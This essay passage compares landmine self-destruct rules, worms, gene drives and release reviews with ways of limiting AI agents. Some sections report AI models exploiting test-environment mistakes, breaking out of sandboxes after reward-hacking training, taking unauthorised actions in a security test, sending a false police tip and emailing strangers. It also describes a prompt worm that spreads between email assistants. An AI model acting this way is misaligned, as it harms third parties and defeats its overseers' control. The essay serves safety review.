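or about 1.2% as much.

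The back-up usually relies on a battery that the mine needs in order to work, so the mine becomes safe when the battery runs out, even if the self-destruct charge fails. An operator can apply the same principle to an AI agent by giving it a login that expires each evening unless a person renews it. If everyone forgets about the agent, it loses its access. If the operator relied on a calendar reminder to switch the agent off, the agent would keep running when nobody read the reminder.

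An expiring login stops protecting anyone once people renew it out of habit or write a script to renew it. Expiry also has no effect on what the agent has already sent out.

### Why many states chose a ban

A year after adopting these limits, many states decided they were not enough. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the members of the 1980 convention could not reach consensus on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, so a separate treaty followed. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans using, stockpiling, producing and transferring them. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Its preamble, in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes mines that kill or maim hundreds of people a week, "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians", and have severe consequences for years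 after they are laid.

A low failure rate doesn't make land usable. If up to ten of 10,000 mines still work, a farmer has to stay out of the whole field because nobody knows which ones, and deminers have to search all of it. According to the mine-clearance charity MAG (*2026 Clearing the Mines report out now*, 2026), deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, an average of about 1,400 square metres for every mine.

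Expiry also fails to protect anyone who steps on a mine in the first month, because a self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other until it expires. Amended Protocol II left gaps much like those of 1907. Long-lasting mines remained lawful inside fenced, marked and monitored areas, which are safe only while somebody maintains the fence, and states could delay compliance for their existing mines until late 2007. A ban is easier to enforce because an inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine does not have to test whether it would expire.

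The United States has long argued that mines which reliably switch themselves off avoid the lasting danger that led to the ban. The mine-day figures partly support this, but the argument holds only if every army and armed group pays for the more complicated mine.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the ban, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The five states remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its 30-day and 120-day limits have become important for them again.

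Mines and similar explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The count includes victims of unexploded ordnance, such as shells that failed to go off. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), from the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, gives 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, a total of 6,885. The other 44 may be people for whom nobody recorded whether they survived. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. The European withdrawals are very unlikely to have contributed, since the first took effect in the last week of the year.

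The 2025 total is about 133 people a week, compared with the "hundreds" in the treaty's 1997 preamble. The two figures were counted differently, but the ICRC also sees a vast decrease in mine victims since the treaty. The ban seems to have done a great deal of good even though the largest military powers have not joined it, but it could not prevent new use in places such as Myanmar.

### The same limits for autonomous weapons

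The ICRC wants states to learn from the use of mines before more advanced autonomous weapons spread. In an earlier version of its paper, the ICRC observed that armed forces have used mines with much less restriction than other autonomous weapons, which they mostly keep away from civilians. It proposes a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for the rest.

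The limit on targets would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC compares two weapons. One responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other looks for utility trucks used by soldiers, but fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks. Whether a truck is a lawful target can also change within an hour, after the weapon has started its search.

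Limits on area and duration address that problem of change, because more can happen before a strike over a larger area or a longer time. A limit on scale would cap the number of attacks one weapon can make. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses a similar cap. It exempts weapons that release fewer than ten smaller bombs if, among other conditions, each bomb can detect and attack a single object and has self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

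If nobody can supervise an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time, the ICRC would require the weapon to destroy or disable itself, with a back-up as in Amended Protocol II. Such a feature makes a badly planned attack less dangerous, but the ICRC says it doesn't by itself fulfil the attacker's legal duty to take precautions.

ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* presents the proposed restrictions as consistent with current military practice, but states disagree about whether to make them binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms, while Russia contends that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. Most participating governments replied that this law was not written with automated targeting in mind. The ICRC derives many of its own limits from existing law, which gives Russia's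 argument some support, but states interpret that law differently. The ICRC's proposals also name the kinds of limit without giving figures as precise as one hour or one in 1,000, so those would still have to be negotiated.

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the question at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. On 21 November they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, they gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether it will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes those states as "supporting or open to" negotiations.

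*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a supporter's account of the conference's last night. Around 2 a.m., the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Swiss president of the conference still called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

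Supporters of a mine ban faced the same obstacle in 1996 and left to negotiate elsewhere. Løvold thinks that states serious about restricting autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. The United States and Russia would probably not join such a treaty, just as they have not joined the mine ban. The treaty could still influence other armies and the companies that supply them, but the two states would be free to keep using the weapons.

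### Who, how many and how fast

A civilian operator can set the same kinds of limit without waiting for a treaty. The closest equivalent to a limit on targets is a list of permitted recipients, which blocks contact with any other address. A list of 50 volunteers would have prevented the thank-you emails to strangers in AI Village, whether or not the agents understood why strangers might object.

These lists fail when an entry covers more people than it seems to. An email address may belong to a mailing list with 10,000 members, and an approved website may let any visitor publish publicly. The list therefore has to specify what the system may do at each address. For example, an agent that only needs to download from a public software library should not have permission to upload there.

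Caps are useful when the operator cannot name the recipients. A cap on the total number limits how many people the action can affect, and a cap on the rate gives somebody time to notice a problem. If an agent contacts *r* people an hour, and *t* hours pass before somebody stops it, it will have contacted

*r* × *t* people, or the total cap if that is lower

Suppose an agent sends 200 messages an hour, and the first complaint arrives overnight and goes unread for eight hours. Without a cap, 1,600 more people receive a message in that time. A limit of ten messages an hour reduces that to 80, and a total cap of 50 keeps it to at most 50. The operator could also halve the harm by reading complaints in half the time, but a cap works even when nobody is awake to read them.

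An operator can comply with a cap of 50 messages per agent and still defeat its purpose by running a hundred agents, so the cap should apply to the total across everything the operator runs. Caps also limit the number of actions regardless of how serious each one is. The false murder tip in Philadelphia was a single submission, which any cap above zero would have allowed, so the cap for forms like that one should be zero.

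### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the operator gives something to a small group first and extends it to others only if nothing goes wrong. The security company CrowdStrike did not do this on 19 July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update to software that protects businesses' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to receive its updates, but the crashes also affected the customers' passengers and patients, who had not. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

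According to the root cause analysis CrowdStrike published that August, the new file used a 21st piece of input, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble because they did not depend on the 21st. An automatic checker should have rejected the new file, but it was itself faulty. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the main program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it sent these smaller data files to everyone at once to protect customers quickly against new attacks.

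CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the file to a random 1% of those machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A first stage of 0.1%, or 8,500 machines, would have revealed the fault just as clearly. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

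This case was well suited to staging, because the fault was immediate and affected nearly every machine that loaded the file. A fault that harms one recipient in 100,000 will usually go unnoticed in a first stage of 1,000, just as it could in a small pilot. Staging also misses slow harm if the operator moves to the next stage before the harm appears. Staging a security patch leaves customers in the later stages open to attack while they wait.

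The operator also has to hear about the harm. CrowdStrike's customers called within minutes, but someone who receives false medical advice from a newly released agent may never connect it with the release, and bystanders usually do not know they are part of a first stage. Because the first group takes a risk that benefits everyone after them, the operator should begin with its own staff or volunteers, and take into account that they may be better prepared than the public. Staging is of little use for anything the first group can pass on, since a document given to ten people may reach everyone by evening.

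### Isolation that somebody has tested

Isolation prevents an action from affecting anything outside a boundary, as long as the boundary holds. Anthropic reviewed its methods in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after its practice exercises turned out to be connected to the internet. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

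Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed. Testers should also have the model try to get out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, so that a stuck agent does not look for one elsewhere. Instructions should state which targets and actions are in scope. They should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be wrong and a model that believes it has a reason to dismiss a real website as fake. A monitor given the scope should end any run that goes outside it and alert a person.

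A second layer helps only if it can fail separately from the first. If two layers each leak in one run out of 100, and the leaks are independent, both leak in one run out of 10,000. The second layer adds very little if a single misunderstanding between two companies can open both, as easily happens when the same people configure them.

Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of its closed environment to reach something forbidden outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. Those mistakes are a good reason to repeat the check before each evaluation.

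Some tests need internet access, so they can't be fully isolated. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test it ran, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions during the test. For tests like this, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its scope. Isolation also doesn't work for actions meant to reach people, such as public warnings.

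### Penalising side effects

All the limits described so far are external and do not change the system's own aims. Anthropic says the same of its new measures, which can contain a model but do not explain why it was willing to cause harm. Researchers tried to build restraint into a system's aims well before AI agents could send email.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a robot that has to carry a box across a room. A vase stands in the shortest path. If the robot earns its reward only for delivering the box, it has no reason to avoid knocking over the vase. One proposed remedy was to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

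adjusted reward = task reward − λ × change to the world

Here λ (lambda) is a number that sets how much side effects matter. Suppose that the short path earns 10 and a detour earns 9. Moving the box counts as 2 units of change on either path, and breaking the vase adds 3. The robot's options are then worth:

Short path: 10 − 5λ

Detour: 9 − 2λ

Doing nothing: 0

The detour is best when λ is between 1/3 and 4.5. The robot breaks the vase if λ is lower and stands still if it is higher. In a real task, nobody knows in advance where this range lies, or whether there is one.

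Choosing a baseline for measuring change is also hard. If researchers measure change from the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, for example by preventing someone from eating their lunch. If they measure it from what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the robot may undo its own good work. A robot that saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt could later reduce its penalty by smashing the vase, which would have broken without the robot.

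*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and penalises the agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. Breaking a vase is penalised because the vase cannot be made whole again. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proposes a related penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve other goals. A follow-up the same year tested this method in SafeLife, a game with evolving patterns that a careless player destroys. Preserving the ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

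These were mostly small artificial worlds in which a program could track the relevant changes. No one has a comparable measure for an agent that uses email and the open web. A thousand unwanted messages may barely change the world by any physical measure, while a useful public warning may change it a great deal. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the people affected consented. As developers began building agents on language models, they started describing the restraint they wanted in words and training models to follow the description.

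### Written rules about third parties

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, covers much of what a reviewer would ask about bystanders. Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. It should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, and it is held to a higher standard for actions it takes without being asked. When it works autonomously, it should take special care before a destructive action, since the moment before is often the best time to pause for human confirmation. Most of this guidance leaves room for judgement, but a few absolute prohibitions cover extreme cases, such as helping to attack power grids or water systems.

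OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has included rules on agents' scope since September 2025. Under these rules, an agent that works on its own should have an agreed scope that covers acceptable side effects and sets a time when the agent must stop unless a person extends the limit. This time limit resembles the expiry rule for mines, except that it depends on the agent's willingness to comply.

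Written rules like these can cover situations that nobody listed. An operator who never thought of police tip lines would not have blocked them, but a model that had fully learned a rule against deceiving third parties would still have left the tip form blank.

Models don't follow such rules reliably. Claude's constitution warns against deciding too readily, when stuck on a task, that a situation is unreal or that a boundary does not apply. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both did something very similar to this in the security tests.

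Training can also undermine the rules. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating, or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its closed environment and attacked third parties' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents in its security tests.

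The length of a task makes an unreliable rule much weaker. Suppose a model respects a boundary in 99% of the decisions where it matters, and that a long task contains 500 such decisions. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it respects the boundary every time is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. Real decisions are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. But a cap of 20 messages, enforced by separate software, is as strict at the 500th decision as at the first. It makes sense to use outside limits wherever the operator can state the boundary as a number, an address or a date, and to rely on the model's training for the forms and strangers that nobody thought to list.

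## Deciding whether to release something that spreads by itself

Caps, expiry dates and staged releases leave the operator in control of something after an action starts, such as a login, a sending program or the next stage. Something that copies itself needs none of these to keep spreading, so a reviewer who later changes their mind has nothing to switch off. The operator decides once, before anyone has seen how it behaves outside the laboratory. The best-studied examples are *computer worms*, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and *gene drives*, which are engineered genes passed to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring.

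How far such a thing spreads depends mostly on *R*, the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it stops working. If *R* is below 1, a single release leads on average to

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*) copies

The expected total is 2 copies if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If *R* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Unless chance ends the spread early, it continues until there is nowhere left to spread or somebody finds a way to stop it. An operator who estimates *R* at 0.9 when it is 1.1 expects 10 copies and may cause an outbreak.

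### Four computer worms

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet to show that its security was weak. The worm had no instructions to destroy anything. According to the appeal court's judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), it queried each machine to check for an existing copy, and usually moved on if the answer was yes. Morris expected some programmers to fake that answer, so he made the worm install another copy one time in seven regardless. He underestimated how often machines would be queried. Copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

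A rate of one in seven seems cautious, so a reviewer could easily have missed the fault. A trial on a few dozen isolated machines would probably have revealed it. Morris also had no independent way to stop the worm. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the message had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging and arrived too late.

In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading among Windows computers, somebody released another worm, Welchia, apparently to repair the damage. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and was due to delete itself at the start of 2004. But while looking for machines to repair, it generated so much traffic that it overwhelmed networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. That September it disabled the system that the State Department used to check visa applicants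 for criminal or terrorist links. The owners of the repaired machines had not asked for the repairs, and they could already get the same patch from Microsoft.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, had a much narrower purpose. Its makers, who most analysts believe were the United States and Israel, wanted to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Stuxnet did nothing visible on almost all of them, because its destructive part ran only when it found the particular equipment that Natanz used, but owners still had to find and remove it. Rowe's *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons* estimated the collateral damage at $2.9 million, or about $29 for each machine in Symantec's count.

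NotPetya had no such limits. It appeared in Ukraine in June 2017 and made the data on infected computers permanently unreadable. Within hours it reached companies around the world, including some in Russia, whose military the US and British governments later blamed for the attack. The shipping company Maersk lost the use of nearly its whole network, and lorries queued outside port terminals that could no longer process containers. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, published in Wired in 2018, puts the total damage at more than $10 billion, based on a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Greenberg. The losses Greenberg lists for six large companies add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total rests on that assessment. Half the total would still be more than 1,700 times Rowe's figure for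 Stuxnet.

### Limits on spread and limits on damage

Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their targets. People outside the target had to remove Stuxnet from their computers, while NotPetya destroyed their businesses' data. A reviewer therefore has to ask separately where the copies can spread and what each copy will do there.

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued in 2017 that, contrary to common belief, a cyber weapon can be discriminating if it meets two conditions. The attacker must be able to direct it at designated targets, and it must minimise significant harm to everyone else. They count harm from the copying itself, so in their view the Morris worm would fail and Stuxnet would pass easily.

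Meeting these conditions requires a great deal of information. The weapon has to identify its target on arrival, ideally from something as specific as the serial numbers of components. The attacker also has to know who else depends on the target. In one example, a foreign ministry's mail server turns out to serve the health ministry too. Monitoring an attack for side effects helps only with connections that somebody already knows about.

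A limit on spread and a limit on damage can each serve as a backup for the other. Stuxnet relied heavily on its limit on damage, so a fault in the test that recognised Natanz could have broken industrial equipment in several countries. A tighter limit on spread would have kept the damage from such a fault closer to the target. The Morris worm relied instead on a rule that restrained copying. When that rule failed, the copies overloaded machines even though the worm carried no destructive payload.

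Neither limit prevents reuse. The victims of a worm can take it apart and adapt it, unlike a bomb, which destroys itself when it explodes. Bellovin, Landau and Lin suggest that after an attack, the attackers could reveal the security flaws they exploited so that potential victims can fix them. But publishing a flaw also helps anyone who wants to attack people who are slow to fix it.

The three scholars were writing about conflict between states. A civilian operator has no comparable justification for leaving even an inactive program on a stranger's computer, so a tight limit on damage would not make a civilian worm acceptable.

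### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A gene drive changes these odds, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In an animal that inherits one copy of the drive, CRISPR cuts the matching ordinary gene, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so the animal has two copies of the drive to pass on.

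A simple model shows how fast this works. Suppose that a share *q* of all copies of the gene in a population are the drive version. If animals mate at random, *q*² of them have two drive copies and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one. Animals with two copies always pass the drive on. Animals with one copy would normally do so half the time, but the drive converts the ordinary gene in a share *c* of cases, which raises the probability to (1 + *c*)/2. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

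*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + *c*)/2 = *q* + *c*·*q*(1 − *q*)

If *c* is zero, the frequency does not change, as with an ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carrier. Each population in the table starts at a frequency of 1%.

| Generation | No drive (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 11% | 37% |
| 7 | 1% | 15% | 58% |
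| 10 | 1% | 41% | 99% |

With a conversion rate of 0.9, the drive's frequency in the gene pool passes one half in the seventh generation, when about 83% of animals carry at least one copy. If a generation takes a month, regulators would have little time to react.

Releasing fewer animals delays the spread only slightly. While the gene drive is rare, its frequency multiplies by about 1.9 each generation, so a release 10,000 times smaller reaches the same result only about 14 generations later. In a real population, chance might eliminate such a small release, but a reviewer could hardly rely on that.

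The model also leaves out any disadvantage to the drive's carriers. If carriers have *f* times as many offspring as ordinary animals, a rare drive spreads when *f*(1 + *c*) is greater than 1. At *c* = 0.5, it can therefore spread even if carriers have nearly a third fewer offspring, a disadvantage that would soon eliminate an ordinary gene.

### When a small trial is not small

Some researchers hoped that resistance would contain gene drives. Cells sometimes repair the cut made by a drive without copying the drive, which can leave a gene that the drive no longer recognises. Natural selection favours these resistant genes over a drive that reduces its carriers' survival or reproduction, so such a drive is unlikely to take over a large population permanently.

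Noble, Adlam and colleagues found in simulations that resistance to a gene drive may arise too late to prevent its spread (*Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, 2018). In the simulations, they released 15 animals with two drive copies each into a population of 500 and gave carriers a 10% disadvantage. At conversion rates of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9, the drive on average permanently changed most of the population, either by spreading or by leaving resistant genes behind. At a rate of 0.5, ten animals were almost always enough to establish the drive. Using the paper's formula for species with large families, the equivalent number for malaria mosquitoes would be a little over 30.

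Isolation did not help much either. When the team divided the animals into five linked populations and released the drive in one, the drive would almost certainly reach another if just one animal migrated every two generations. To keep the drive below a tenth of the population at its peak, more than half of the genes had to be resistant before the release. An earlier survey of wild flour beetles had found that, on average, about a tenth of the genes were resistant.

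These results apply to drives that alter a population and leave it alive. A drive designed to suppress a species might destroy its local hosts before reaching the next population. Noble and colleagues say such drives need their own models. They also left out much of the local ecology. They thought most laboratory drives were unlikely to cause ecological harm, and worried more that unauthorised spread would turn the public against research that might save millions of lives.

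Their findings are a problem for staged testing, which the US National Academies had recommended in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016). The Academies found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives into the environment, but enough potential benefit to justify laboratory work and highly controlled field trials. They advised researchers to move from one phase to the next only after assessing ecological risks, and to involve the public throughout. Noble and colleagues object that a self-sustaining drive might spread beyond the test population in a field trial, even on an apparently isolated island. If ten animals can establish the drive, then the field trial is itself a release, and the review that was supposed to follow it would come too late to prevent one.

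Researchers have found several ways to restore staged testing. One is to test the useful genetic change without the drive. Imperial College London's Transmission Zero project plans to do this with a change that makes mosquitoes worse at carrying malaria, and will add the drive only if the change proves safe and effective, according to the college's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*. Another is to split the drive's parts between separate strains. *Gene drive capable mosquitoes suppress patient derived malaria* describes mosquitoes from Tanzania whose genetic changes spread efficiently only when a second strain supplies the cutting enzyme.

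In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, Noble, Min and colleagues (2019) proposed the *daisy-chain drive*, which is meant to stop spreading by itself. In a chain of three parts, part C drives part B, and part B drives part A, which carries the useful change. Nothing drives C, so on average only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it. If C has any disadvantage, natural selection gradually removes it. B then loses its drive, and later A does too, so the chain stops without anyone intervening.

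A daisy-chain gene drive may not stop where its designers intended. In its 2020 opinion, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, the European Food Safety Authority called such drives theoretical and expected only "some degree of spatial restriction". *Daisy-chain gene drives* (Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) modelled how resistance, weak cutting and fitness costs could affect their performance. *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general trade-off. Drives that spread only above a high starting frequency are easier to confine than those that can start from a few animals, but they are harder to introduce because they need a large release.

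Researchers could try to undo a harmful gene drive by releasing a second one that cuts out or overwrites the first. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that the second drive would itself leave engineered genes in the wild population. Nobody could recall it either, and the people approving it would be acting in a hurry after misjudging the first release.

### The cost of waiting

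A regulator can reconsider a refusal next year but cannot reconsider a release. Economists say that the refusal has *option value*, because it keeps a choice open. Suppose that another year of study has a probability *p* of revealing a flaw that would cause irreversible harm *H*, and that the delay itself costs *D*. Waiting is then worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *D*

*H* is small for most software because the operator can withdraw a bad version, but for a gene drive it includes everything that happens after the mistake is discovered.

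*D* can be very large too. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa, according to the World Health Organization figures in Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos*. If a drive could prevent a tenth of these deaths, about 61,000 more people would die for each year of delay. On this calculation alone, a year's delay with a 1% chance of finding a fatal flaw would be justified only if the flaw threatened more than six million lives. The calculation assumes that the drive would work in the wild, which nobody has shown, and ignores ecological harm. But it does show that refusing to release the drive is not automatically the cautious choice, because the people whom malaria will kill next year are also bystanders to the decision.

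The purpose of a release matters as much as the numbers. Noble and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining drives are best suited to problems such as malaria, where the aim is to affect every wild population of a species. The operator then wants the drive to spread widely, so the review has to cover the species' whole range from the start. The same spread would be a disaster for an operator who wants to remove rats from only one island.

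### Where field projects stand

Nobody has released gene drive mosquitoes in the wild, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). Target Malaria, an international research consortium with funding from the Gates Foundation, wants to reduce populations of the mosquito species that carry most malaria in Africa and hopes to begin gene drive field trials there by 2030. Think Global Health reported in August 2026 that the consortium was working in Uganda with strains that have no drive and had no release planned there. Transmission Zero has been aiming to complete its application for the first field trials by the end of 2026. Those trials would use mosquitoes without a drive and could start in early 2027. A University of California team first visited Annobón, an island belonging to Equatorial Guinea, in March 2026 to collect mosquitoes and look for sampling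 sites, according to UC Davis Vector Genetics Lab's *Launching a New Field Site*.

The project that had gone furthest was in Burkina Faso, where Target Malaria released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August 2025. In *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, Kupferschmidt (2025) called it the first release of its kind in Africa. The researchers had modified the males to father almost only sons, but had not given them a gene drive.

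Target Malaria had permits from the national biosafety and environmental agencies, approval from a health research ethics committee, and the agreement of the villages at its field sites. A week after the release, the authorities told it to suspend all work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project. The same ministry supervised the biosafety agency, which had issued its permit six weeks earlier. Officials sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and said they would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

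It is hard to tell what the government objected to. A coalition of local groups had criticised the release. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes Target Malaria as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. Either or both could explain the objection.

The order could still take effect because the mosquitoes had no drive. In the simple model, a gene with *c* = 0 does not increase, and one with a disadvantage declines. If the males had carried a working drive like the one Noble and colleagues simulated, 16,000 would have been roughly 500 times the number needed for it to spread in the model, and the government would have withdrawn permission 11 days too late.

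### Who can consent for a population

A village's consent to a release differs from a patient's consent to an operation because a resident who objects cannot opt out of the mosquitoes. The agreement is a collective decision that binds a minority, like a vote to build a road. Its quality depends on the process, including who attended the meetings, whether women and tenants could speak freely, and whether the people asking for permission also supplied all the information.

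Villagers also have authority only over their own village. They can reasonably decide about mosquitoes that will live and die nearby, but a self-sustaining gene drive would spread further. National regulators can decide for a larger area, and a government can claim to speak for people it never consulted. That claim is weaker when the government took power by force, as Burkina Faso's did. Mosquitoes also cross national borders, and Think Global Health raises the case of neighbouring countries "that never consented".

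International rules do not settle who must agree to a release. In 2018, the members of the UN biodiversity convention called for risk assessment and, where appropriate, "the consent, approval, or involvement of potentially affected communities", according to Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018). These terms give communities very different powers, since a community can stop a project that needs its consent, but involvement may mean no more than a meeting. Some campaigners wanted a halt on releases and experiments, but the African Union and more than 100 researchers opposed it, and the members declined to adopt it. The guidance on assessing gene drive risks that the members adopted in 2024 is voluntary, according to Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024).

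One option is to require every country in the mosquito's range to agree. This would respect each country's right to refuse, but it would let one government keep a working treatment from all the others. That is the same problem as Hansson's "society of stalemates", with states in place of residents. Alternatively, a majority of countries could decide through a regional body such as the African Union, but the mosquitoes would then also spread to the countries that voted against the release.

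Neither rule is fully satisfactory, but the people who decide can at least represent everywhere the release could reach. Agreement from the villages and national regulators seems enough for mosquitoes without a gene drive, because the effects should stay mostly local and fade. For a self-sustaining drive, a body that represents the whole range should decide before the first field trial. I would give a dissenting country the right to a hearing, independent evidence and a plan for monitoring and compensation, but probably not a veto if there were strong evidence that the drive would save lives.

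The trustworthiness of trial results depends partly on who runs the trials. Think Global Health proposes that developers supply the mosquitoes and safety data but do not also act as main sponsor, public advocate and judge. Independent African-led groups would run the trials, national authorities would approve them, and transparent rules would set out when to stop them. Companies that test their own AI agents have the same conflict of interest, and the people affected by those agents have no equivalent of a village meeting where they can raise it.

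### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Most AI agents do not copy themselves, and they are far easier to stop than a worm or a gene drive, which carries everything it needs. The operator can revoke an agent's logins, and the model's provider can cut off its access. If the agent has obtained computers or accounts that its operator does not control, however, revoking the known logins would leave part of it running.

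Unlike the Morris worm, an agent can notice a mistake. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it recognised a real company, but it rarely did so in replays, so a reviewer cannot rely on this ability to limit damage. Stuxnet's check for specific equipment could be treated as a limit because it compared the surroundings with a fixed description, whereas an agent interprets a description written in words and can persuade itself that a real company matches.

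The same flexibility makes an agent's reach harder to predict. A reviewer with enough time could read all of a worm's instructions and list the ways it could spread. Researchers can measure a gene drive's conversion rate, *c*, in a cage for use in a model. An agent has no fixed list of paths and no constant like *c*, because when one route fails it may try another that nobody listed.

Material an agent publishes can outlast the agent. It usually spreads because people copy it, so *R* depends on the public as well as the agent. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is even more like releasing a gene drive, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and sharing the model after its developer withdraws it.

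Text can even behave like a worm when other agents read it. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated in controlled tests that a message could cause AI email assistants to pass it on to further assistants. Suppose that each agent forwards such a message to 20 others, and that 4% of those forward it in turn. Then

*R* = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8

and one message leads to about five forwarding agents in total. If agents come to have 40 contacts each, *R* rises to 1.6 and the message can keep spreading. The sender has changed nothing, so a review that was correct when the message went out could be wrong a year later.

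A gene drive against malaria may have to spread by itself to work, because nobody can treat every mosquito. By contrast, it is hard to think of a civilian task that would require an AI agent to copy itself onto strangers' machines. Welchia did not need to spread to make its repairs, since owners could install the patch themselves. A reviewer can therefore refuse self-copying by default and ask the operator to justify any exception.

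For everything else, the useful test is whether anything would continue after the operator withdrew permission. An operator can find out by starting the agent on a harmless task in a closed environment, revoking its access halfway through, and looking for anything still active, such as a scheduled job, a second agent it started, or a login that nobody listed. This search will not find public posts and messages, so the reviewer has to judge them before they go out, by the same standard as any other irreversible release.

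## Choosing where a human approves, watches or stops

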